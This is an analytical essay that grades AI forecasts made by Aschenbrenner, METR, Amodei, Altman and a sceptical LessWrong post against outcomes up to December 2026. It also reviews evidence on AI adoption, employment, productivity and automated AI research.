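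### Aschenbrenner's arithmetic

Aschenbrenner counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. In the abstract for a talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), he estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year (a factor of 3.2), and that better algorithms add another half. Halving the computing power needed for a given performance counts the same as doubling the computing power used, and researchers at Epoch AI had estimated that this happened about every eight months. Aschenbrenner called the combined total effective compute. At one order of magnitude a year, it would grow 10,000-fold over the four years after GPT-4's release in 2023.

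Effective compute had grown by a similar amount between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and in Aschenbrenner's view the models had gone from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student. He thought a second jump of the same size would take them to the level of a PhD or an expert. His range for the increase was three to six orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold to a millionfold, according to a summary of Aschenbrenner (2024), *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

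The third part of Aschenbrenner's forecast is "unhobbling", his word for changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Companies had turned GPT-3 into a chatbot by tuning it for conversation. He expected them to add memory, computer use and time to think, until the chatbot became an agent that a firm could employ like a remote worker. He did not quantify this part.

The date depends heavily on the yearly rates. If computing power and algorithms each contributed 0.3 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.5, the increase of four orders of magnitude would take almost seven years, until near the end of 2029. Aschenbrenner also argued that the present pace cannot last, because much of it comes from companies spending several times more on each generation of models, and they will run out of additional money, chips and electricity. He therefore thought AGI was much more likely in the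 late 2020s than in any later period of the same length.

### From computing power to jobs

Researchers have measured how a model's error in predicting text falls as computing power rises. Nobody has measured a similar relationship for the ability to do a job, so Aschenbrenner used school ages as a substitute. This scale is poor because GPT-4 knew more law and medicine than any high-school student but, unlike a student with a summer job, did not remember the next day what a manager had explained. He also based the scale on a single jump in ability, which he assumed would repeat.

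The step from a model with expert knowledge to one that can replace remote staff depends mostly on unhobbling, the only part of the forecast without a number. Someone could accept every figure for computing power and algorithms and still expect only a very knowledgeable chatbot in 2027. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that the forecast relied on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself treated the shortage of new training text as a serious uncertainty.

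His best reply was that earlier doubters had underestimated AI. In 2021, professional forecasters expected AI to solve about 13% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, by mid-2022, but a Google model solved 50%. If models keep acquiring abilities that people say they lack, it is reasonable to bet that they will acquire the next ones too. But MATH scores, like bar exam scores, are a poor guide to how well a model can do a job.

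Most of the claims that have since fallen due were about tests and money:

| Claim in June 2024 | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters GPQA, a test of graduate-level science | Within one or two model generations | OpenAI's o1 passed the experts' average in September 2024 | Right |
| Models improve greatly by thinking for longer | By 2027 | o1 began this in September 2024 | Right |
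| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reaches $10 billion | Early 2025 at the latest | June 2025 | Close |
| World investment in AI reaches $500 billion a year | 2026 | Four American companies alone planned to spend about $650 billion, mostly on data centres | Right |
| AI outpaces many college graduates | 2025–2026 | True in programming and mathematics, doubtful in open-ended work | Depends on the measure |
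| AI can replace remote workers | 2027 | Agents still fail at many tasks of a few hours | Not yet due |

This good record supports Aschenbrenner's estimates of company spending and model scores, and on money it is better than Leyden's or Kokotajlo's. The claims that matter for a new era are those about graduates and remote workers, and he gave no observation that would show whether they were true. He also expected the American government to take over AGI development, probably around 2027 or 2028. It had not done so by December 2026.

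### How METR measures a time horizon

A measurement by METR partly fills the gap between computing power and jobs, because it expresses AI ability as an amount of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks. The shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longest was an eight-hour job that involved making a program for testing share trades run 30 times faster.

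METR then paid software engineers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. On the longer tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, so an AI system that succeeds half the time is closer to human performance than it sounds.

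Each AI system attempted each task about eight times, and METR marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Success became rarer as tasks grew longer. To summarise the decline, the researchers fitted a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

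Kwa and colleagues found that a system's 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A ratio of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. On that curve, a system with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20% of the time on five-hour tasks. Extending the curve gives 95% success only on tasks of about two minutes, though METR had too little data to measure such high success rates with confidence.

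A different curve would change these figures. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) examines a simpler model, in which every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. Under this model, the same system would complete 80% of 19-minute tasks but only 3% of five-hour ones. The horizon therefore describes performance well in the middle of the range, but estimates for the shortest and longest tasks depend heavily on the choice of curve.

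Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best system in March 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, compared with two seconds for GPT-2. The horizon had doubled about every seven months between the two systems (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

### What the time horizon leaves out

A horizon of ten hours means that an AI system succeeds half the time on test tasks that take a person ten hours. People often misread it as the time the system spends working, which may be only minutes, or as a claim that the system can do whatever a person can do in ten hours. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that the tasks are almost all about software and that half is a low standard of success. That standard would be unacceptable for an accountant preparing tax returns, but it can be very useful for work that is easy to check, because a firm can run the system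 several times and keep the attempt that passes.

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further and argues that the measure is almost uninformative about AI replacing workers. Every task can be marked automatically, none involves other people or AI systems, and few penalise mistakes or limit resources. METR had itself listed these differences from real work. It had also scored the longer tasks for "messiness", using 16 features of real work, and AI systems did worse on the messier ones. But their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks, which is some evidence that the trend is not confined to tidy problems. This evidence is limited because even the messier tasks were marked automatically.

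Familiarity with the work also greatly affects how long people take. When METR timed people on a few repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI systems performed as the contractors' times predicted. A one-hour horizon measured against newcomers may therefore correspond to only a few minutes of work for an employee who knows the system.

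A straight line on METR's chart also does not show that equal steps along it were equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking half an hour, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond that length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

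### The forecast for November 2026

Suppose that someone in March 2025 had extended the seven-month trend by 20 months. That is 2.9 doublings, which turn one hour into about seven. Shorter doubling times give very different results:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | 7 hours |
| 4 months | 5 | 32 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | 47 hours |

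*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months requires doubling every 4.2 months on average. The long-run trend had therefore underestimated the horizon by a factor of almost four.

The two figures in this comparison come from different tests, however, because the old test had become too easy for the models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already added longer tasks in January and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. *METR Time Horizons* calculated from this update that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months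 still amounts to tenfold growth a year.

Even the enlarged test soon became too easy. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and METR had guessed the human times for many of those. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the analysis lowered recent results by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

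For the November report, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. The 27-hour figure applies to new, harder tasks whose answers a computer can check. It may understate what the models would have scored on tasks like the old ones, or overstate it if METR overestimated how long people would need. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in the human times could raise or lower any horizon by a factor of 2.3, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. An error that large would put the true figure between 12 and 62 hours, and even 12 hours is well above the seven that the old trend predicted.

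The November figure is close to a published forecast that Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, made in January 2026. Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of a figure between 15 and 40 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought this much too low. Because the tests differ, the November figure doesn't settle which judgement was better, but it is a reason to be wary of revising a forecast sharply after one noisy measurement.

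The new figures also imply an earlier date than METR's forecast. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in about mid-2029. Starting from 27 hours, it would reach that length in September 2027 if it kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in June 2028 at the old seven-month rate.

If effective compute grew tenfold a year throughout, as Aschenbrenner estimated, each tenfold increase went with a horizon about 3.3 times as long under the seven-month trend and ten times as long at the recent pace. The relationship between computing power and human work has therefore changed, so counting orders of magnitude could not have given the right answer by itself. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Aschenbrenner would call that change "unhobbling", which he left out of his calculation.

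### Checkable tasks and real research

Companies train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks a computer cannot check, and METR's new tests support this. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers found none of these designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

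OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its own staff's work, estimates that agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

By these figures, the 50% horizon for OpenAI's research is roughly two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's estimate of 27 hours. The researchers' familiarity with their own systems could explain a difference of that size, given METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the tasks that agents complete at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

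Naam also argues that progress is much slower on real work than on benchmarks. That may be right for tasks agents complete 80% of the time, but OpenAI's other figures suggest faster progress at lower success rates. In October its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at the March success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's original trend. This evidence suggests that agents are quickly becoming able to complete longer research tasks some of the time, but are becoming reliable enough to work unsupervised much more slowly.

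### Amodei's "powerful AI"

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models before anyone else, which gives their forecasts some extra weight, but those forecasts also help them raise money. In October 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about what would happen after "powerful AI" arrives. He defined this as AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He wrote that it could come as early as 2026, or take much longer.

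The definition is unusually detailed, but the date is as loose as Shumer's "could be here". Anthropic was firmer in March 2025, when it told the American government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. By December 2026, AI had met some parts of the definition. It had proved unsolved theorems, one of Amodei's examples, but had not written extremely good novels, which was another. In *AI #196*, a newsletter issue from late November, Zvi Mowshowitz still judged AI remarkably bad at writing. METR's 27 hours is about three working days, at a 50% success rate and only on checkable tasks, which is still short of the "weeks" in the definition. No public system met the whole definition, though Anthropic's window had a few months left.

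In the same essay Amodei expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which would be very fast but would still take years rather than months. He argued that intelligence alone would not be enough, because experiments take time, some data do not exist yet, and laws and habits slow people down. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise much the same obstacles, but Amodei expects clever systems to find ways round many of them.

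In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By that autumn, Anthropic said this was roughly true of some of its teams, but it was clearly not true of the software industry as a whole.

### Altman's "novel insights" and the proofs of 2026

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Sam Altman wrote that agents that can do real cognitive work had arrived that year, that systems that can work out novel insights would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027.

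Grading a prediction of "novel insights" requires a criterion, and mathematics provides a strict one. If a problem has been open for decades and many experts have tried to solve it, a correct solution must contain something new, and others can check whether it is correct. Novelty matters as well as correctness. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found solutions that other people had already published, which was useful but not a discovery.

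Genuine results followed within months. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and a proof-writing system called Aristotle proved another of Erdős's problems, number 728, with little human help. Few mathematicians had worked on it, so skeptics could still argue that AI was solving problems that people had neglected.

That reply no longer worked after November 2026, when Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It specifies where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Generations of leading mathematicians had tried to prove it, and a $1 million prize had been on offer since 2000. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It was first 17.4 million lines long, and Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic then used Claude to cut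 it to 76,000.

Altman's forecast for 2026 therefore came true by a wide margin. If "likely" is read as 70%, its Brier score is 0.09. A person took part in the proof, but this doesn't count against the forecast, because Altman predicted systems that can find new ideas and did not say they would do so alone. The result is also strong evidence against the view that language models can only recombine their training text, if that view is taken to rule out discoveries.

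The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence about AI performance on work that a computer cannot check. Models of the same generation as those that helped with the proof proposed tests that METR's staff found useless. Altman did not claim that discoveries would quickly transform daily life. In his essay, he expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he described the singularity as happening bit by bit.

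### The bear case

*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), which appeared on LessWrong two weeks before METR published its trend, is one of the fullest sceptical forecasts. Ruthenis argued that large language models would not lead to AGI. On this view, they solve problems close to those in their training data but lose track when a task requires many steps that build on one another. Ruthenis expected training with rewards to make them reliable tools in particular settings, but not to carry over to work that is hard to check, and expected apparent breakthroughs to turn out to be mostly hype.

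The essay is easier to grade than most, because it commits to many separate claims:

| Claim in March 2025 | What had happened by December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2025 | The best models then solved about 40% of its main set | Wrong, too optimistic |
| Other views of AI progress will lose their support by the end of 2025 | Progress on long tasks sped up | Wrong |
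| Reports of AI making discoveries will prove misleading or cherry-picked | True of the ten Erdős problems, false of the Riemann hypothesis | Wrong by 2026 |
| Agents will gain little ability to stay on course in long tasks | METR's horizon rose from one hour to 27 | Wrong for software |
| Gains will not carry over to work that is hard to check | Models remain weak at judgement, but do more real research tasks | Partly right |
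| Language models will still be only tools in the 2030s | | Not yet due |

Judged by the standard applied to Aschenbrenner, the essay has a worse record than his on claims whose dates have passed. The most important of these claims, about work that is hard to check, has held up best, and the replacement of most office workers depends on it. A sceptic could fairly say that the essay's failed claims all concern programming and mathematics, where it had allowed for some success.

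Ruthenis also did something few forecasters do, which was to name in advance what would undermine the forecast. *A Bear Case* says that if AI solves mathematics, which Ruthenis did not expect, the remaining predictions might be invalid. But the essay doesn't define "solves". Ruthenis could argue that the exception does not apply because one famous proof still leaves important problems open, though someone who had read the essay in 2025 and was then told about the Riemann hypothesis would probably have concluded that it does.

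In the discussion below the essay, Ruthenis still gave language models about a 20% chance of leading to a rapid take-off. Ruthenis expected someone to discover a different approach to AI, probably in the 2030s, and thought that by default everyone would die within a year of the discovery. Ruthenis and Aschenbrenner therefore both expected an abrupt transition, but disagreed about whether the models of the mid-2020s would cause it.

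## What had changed in society by December 2026

Most of the forecasts that had come due by December 2026 were about models, test scores and company revenue. Finding out whether society had changed requires surveys and national statistics from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. It also requires some reason to think that AI caused any change, because a lot else happened in those four years. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates to their highest level in more than two decades, and technology companies laid off many of the people they had hired during the pandemic.

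### How many people use AI, and for how long

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, about one person in seven worldwide, and over 100 million people paid for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). ITHome's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists OpenAI's earlier figures, which rose from 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion a year later. The number therefore more than doubled in ten months and then grew by half in the next twelve. This slowdown is consistent with an S-curve, but people also moved to rival chatbots, so ChatGPT's user count is an imperfect measure of the whole market.

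The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* compares ChatGPT's growth with that of Facebook, which took eight and a half years to reach a billion users. (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) gives six years for Facebook, but Facebook opened in February 2004 and announced a billion monthly users in October 2012.) ChatGPT had an easier start because more than five billion people were online when it opened, while fewer than a billion were when Facebook did.

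Someone counted as a weekly user may ask only one question a week. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economist Allen (2026), reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in November 2025, up from 31% a year earlier, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, for an average of an hour and a half a week, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

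### Comparison with electricity, computers and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than earlier general-purpose technologies, by the measures that exist for each.

| Technology and starting point | What people measured | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity in American factories (1882) | Share of mechanical power | Under 5% after 17 years | About half after 38 years |
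| Personal computer (1981) | Workers using a computer at work | 25% after 3 years | About half after 16 years |
| Internet (1995) | Adults online | 14% in the first year | About half after 5 years |
| Generative AI (2022) | Workers using it at work | 31% after 2 years | 41% after 3 years |

The conventional starting points are Edison's first central power station, the IBM PC, the opening of the internet to full commercial use, and ChatGPT. AI also had an advantage over the other technologies because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned. To use electricity, factory owners had to buy motors and households had to wait for a power line.

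The rows also measure different things, since the electricity figure is a share of factory power and the AI figure counts anyone who used AI at all. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who run the survey behind the AI row, have a closer equivalent to the electricity figure. They estimated that workers spent 5.7% of their hours using generative AI in August 2025. Electricity had a similar share of factory power around 1900, so AI took less than three years to reach a level that electricity reached in about 18.

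Electricity then took another 20 years to supply half of factory power. If AI stayed six times as fast, it would take up half of all working hours by about the end of 2028. There is no strong reason to expect the ratio to hold, because the later stage of electrification required new buildings and new ways of organising work, whereas most use of AI so far has fitted into existing jobs.

### Businesses

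The Census Bureau found that fewer than 6% of American firms used any AI-related technology in 2017, although those firms employed about 18% of workers. It has asked firms about AI every two weeks since September 2023, so this series has no figures from before ChatGPT's release in 2022. The series also has a break in November 2025, when the bureau changed its question, as Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The bureau had been asking whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the previous two weeks, and it began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers tasks such as drafting emails. The share of the largest firms answering yes rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% by February 2026, and the new wording probably explains most of the increase.

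The share of firms using AI varied between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using it within six months. By mid-October the share had reached 24.6%, so firms had slightly underestimated their own adoption. Willison calculates a recent average of 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees.

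President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and the bureau changed the question in its next survey to match. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers then rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" answers fell to 24.2%. Nobody has shown that the new name caused this. Among firms that answered yes or no, the share answering yes rose slightly, from 27% to 28%.

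Large firms are more likely to use AI, so these figures understate the share of people who work at firms that use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The paper also found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in only three or fewer business functions.

Surveys of small businesses give much higher figures. In October 2026, Goldman Sachs reported that 86% of the graduates of its training programme for small businesses used AI, up from 56% in 2024. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) adds that only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found 66%, up from 23% in 2023, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses*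 (2026). People who sign up for a business course are probably keener than most to try new tools, so the Census figure is a better guide to the average firm. But only about 10% of the businesses contacted by the bureau respond, so the Census figure may also be biased.

### Jobs in the national figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment was still only 4.0%, compared with about 3.6% when ChatGPT came out. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* explains that the labour force had shrunk by about 1.04 million in a year, and people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. If all of those million people were still looking, the rate would be about 4.6%, still ordinary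 by American standards.

The details do not point to AI either. Hotels, restaurants and bars lost more than 26,000 jobs in November, and transport and warehousing lost almost 13,000. Few people in those industries do work that a language model could take over. Economists suggested that retirement and tighter immigration had shrunk the labour force. The average working week was 34.4 hours, almost the same as four years earlier.

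About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had not affected employment at their firms in the past three years. The executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, or about 1.1 million American jobs if that happened across the whole economy. Their employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

National figures could easily miss a change that affected only some workers. The best-known evidence is "Canaries in the Coal Mine?", which the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published in August 2025. They used monthly records of millions of workers, supplied by ADP, the largest American payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, then compared how employment in the groups had changed within the same firm.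 A company's general troubles, such as falling sales, should therefore affect all the groups being compared.

"Canaries in the Coal Mine?", a 2025 paper, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to the least exposed occupations. A later version with more recent data reported a 16% fall. The number of software developers in this age group was almost 20% below its peak. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

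Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini at Harvard studied data on 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. They counted a firm as having adopted AI if it had advertised for people to integrate it. Six quarters after adoption, those firms had about 8% fewer junior employees than similar firms that had not adopted it. The difference came mostly from reduced hiring, and the firms had not dismissed more people. Small businesses surveyed by the payments news site PYMNTS were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off (*New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*).

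Two other studies found little effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including programmers, teachers and journalists, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the records for 2023 and 2024 showed no effect on pay or hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than about 1%. The Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations changed only slightly faster in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet.

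The results are less contradictory than they seem, because the Danish study measured the average effect on workers of all ages and the Yale study covered the whole workforce. If 12 million Americans aged 22 to 25 have jobs, and a fifth of them work in the most exposed occupations, a 16% fall in employment within that fifth would be about 400,000 jobs, or 0.2% of American employment. That loss would matter a great deal to people looking for their first programming job, but a study of the whole workforce would not detect it.

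The cause remains disputed. Companies were already advertising fewer software jobs by the second half of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, as interest rates rose and a change in American tax law made software development more expensive. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues replied that the result held when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, so interest rates and overhiring in the technology industry are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Still, payroll records do not show why a firm did not hire someone. AI probably accounts for part of the fall among young workers, but nobody has measured how much.

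Even if AI caused the entire 16% relative fall over about three years, the fall is much smaller than the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs that Shumer, following Amodei, expects by 2031.

### Productivity and growth

American output per hour grew by about 1.4% a year from 2015 to 2019 and by about 2.2% a year from the end of 2022 to mid-2025. The faster rate added almost two percentage points of growth over the later period. Bick, Blandin and Deming used workers' reports of the time AI saved them to calculate that AI could have raised productivity by up to 1.3% over that period, or about two-thirds of the extra growth.

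This is an upper limit, because it assumes that people spend the time they save on equally useful work and estimate their savings correctly, which may not be true. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI but believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and people may now judge their effect more accurately, but the trial is still a reason to be cautious about surveys such as the one cited in Princeton Info's *Census Bureau*, in which 71% of small firms using AI reported higher productivity.

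The executives' answers imply a much smaller effect. About nine in ten reported no change in productivity at their own firms, and on average they expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years. Productivity also picked up in 2023, when few people used AI at work. AI probably caused some of the improvement, particularly towards the end of the period, but less than two-thirds of it.

Economic growth did not speed up. American output grew by almost 3% in both 2023 and 2024 and by about 2% in 2025, close to its average in the decade before the pandemic. In 2025, companies' spending on AI contributed more to growth than their use of it did. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment, about 4% of the economy, accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year. His figure overstates the benefit to the United States, because companies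 imported much of the equipment. Building data centres also raises output whether or not they turn out to be useful.

### Software, research, schools and politics

Some activities changed much more than the economy as a whole.

| Activity | Before ChatGPT | Recent figure | How much is due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions posted on Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers | Over 100,000 a month | About 25,000 in December 2024 | Most, though a decline had begun earlier |
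| Biomedical abstracts written with a language model's help | Almost none | At least 13.5% in 2024 | All |
| British undergraduates using generative AI in assessed work | Almost none | 88% in 2025 | All |
| Americans more concerned than excited about AI | 37% in 2021 | 50% in 2025 | Probably most |

Software development has changed the most. Programmers who used to search for answers or ask strangers now ask a model, and many delegate whole tasks to agents. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) collects figures from the companies that have gone furthest. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by AI use went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The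 spending figures don't show how much more the researchers achieve. These companies also sell the tools, and few employers resemble them.

Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated the figure for research abstracts by looking for words such as "delves" that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. They found that many scientists use AI to write, which is a modest change. Mathematics has changed more deeply, since AI has proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for generations. There has been no similar change in laboratories, partly because cells and patients respond no faster than they used to.

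Students took up AI faster than any profession did. The Higher Education Policy Institute, which ran the British survey, found that 53% of students had used it in assessed work a year earlier. Some universities have returned to handwritten exams, and teachers both use AI and police its use. But pupils still sit in classes of about the same size as in 2022, study for the same number of years, and earn the same qualifications.

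In politics, most of the change in opinion measured by the Pew Research Center had happened by 2023. Governments now treat AI as a matter for presidents and prime ministers. In September 2026 Trump hosted technology executives at the White House, where they signed an accord on AI. He called it "morally binding", while the Speaker of the House described the commitments as voluntary. Trump's new name for the technology has spread slowly even among his allies, appearing in only about one in 12 of Republican politicians' online posts about AI, according to an analysis cited by IBTimes UK. Elections, parties and legislatures still work much as they did before.

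### The argument that institutions set the pace

In December 2026, AI could prove famous theorems, while three-quarters of American firms had not reported using it in the previous two weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how technologies spread predicts a gap like this. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, counts even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". It rejects the view of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species whose arrival would make past experience irrelevant.

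Their argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests, but it missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it on real patients. After a few such experiences, hospitals will reasonably demand long trials of any new system, however good its test scores are. They will still need these trials as models improve, because they have to find out whether a particular model is good.

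Kapoor and colleagues developed the argument in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation called STABL. They classify people's views by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take institutional obstacles seriously. They think many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's harshest critics wrongly assume that a sufficiently intelligent system will overcome these obstacles. They say other people treat existing institutions as fixed and defend them even when they do harm, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

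The statistics up to 2026 support this account, but less strongly than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects on jobs and output, but so should anyone who thinks AI is still too unreliable for most work and will spread very quickly once that changes. Goldman Sachs's finding that few firms had built AI into their operations, though 86% used it, fits either explanation.

### The reply from automated research

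The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks the change could come from inside the AI companies. Until mid-2026 he expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. In November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects automated AI research to produce so much progress in a single year that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

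Progress in mathematics changed Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and three years later they were solving some of the field's most famous problems. Critics reply that AI can prove theorems but has shown little sign of asking deep new questions. Patel agrees but argues that this matters less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so solved puzzles alone are of limited value to them. AI companies mostly want a training method that produces a better model, and they can measure whether they have found one. A system that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could be very useful to them even if it had no deep ideas of its own.

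Kapoor and colleagues have some evidence against this. They asked agents built on leading models to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of AI research consists of problems with a measurable answer. For example, it is easy to measure whether a known method runs 5% faster, but hard to score a decision about which experiment should get a month of a company's computing power.

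Patel also agrees with the sceptics about ordinary jobs. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he repeats what he had said for a year and a half, that current models are poor at learning on the job, which limits their usefulness. His forecast depends on AI research removing that weakness, so disappointing results in the office do not refute it.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the research itself can speed up so much. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he identifies the main disagreement as the "software-only singularity", the theory that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding more efficient methods, with each improvement helping them find the next, so that ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for it is too weak to justify a high probability. If progress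 needs more chips as well as better ideas, it also needs factories and power stations, which take years to build. He gives about a 20% chance that such a singularity will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, who took part in the same discussion, puts the chance at more than 50%.

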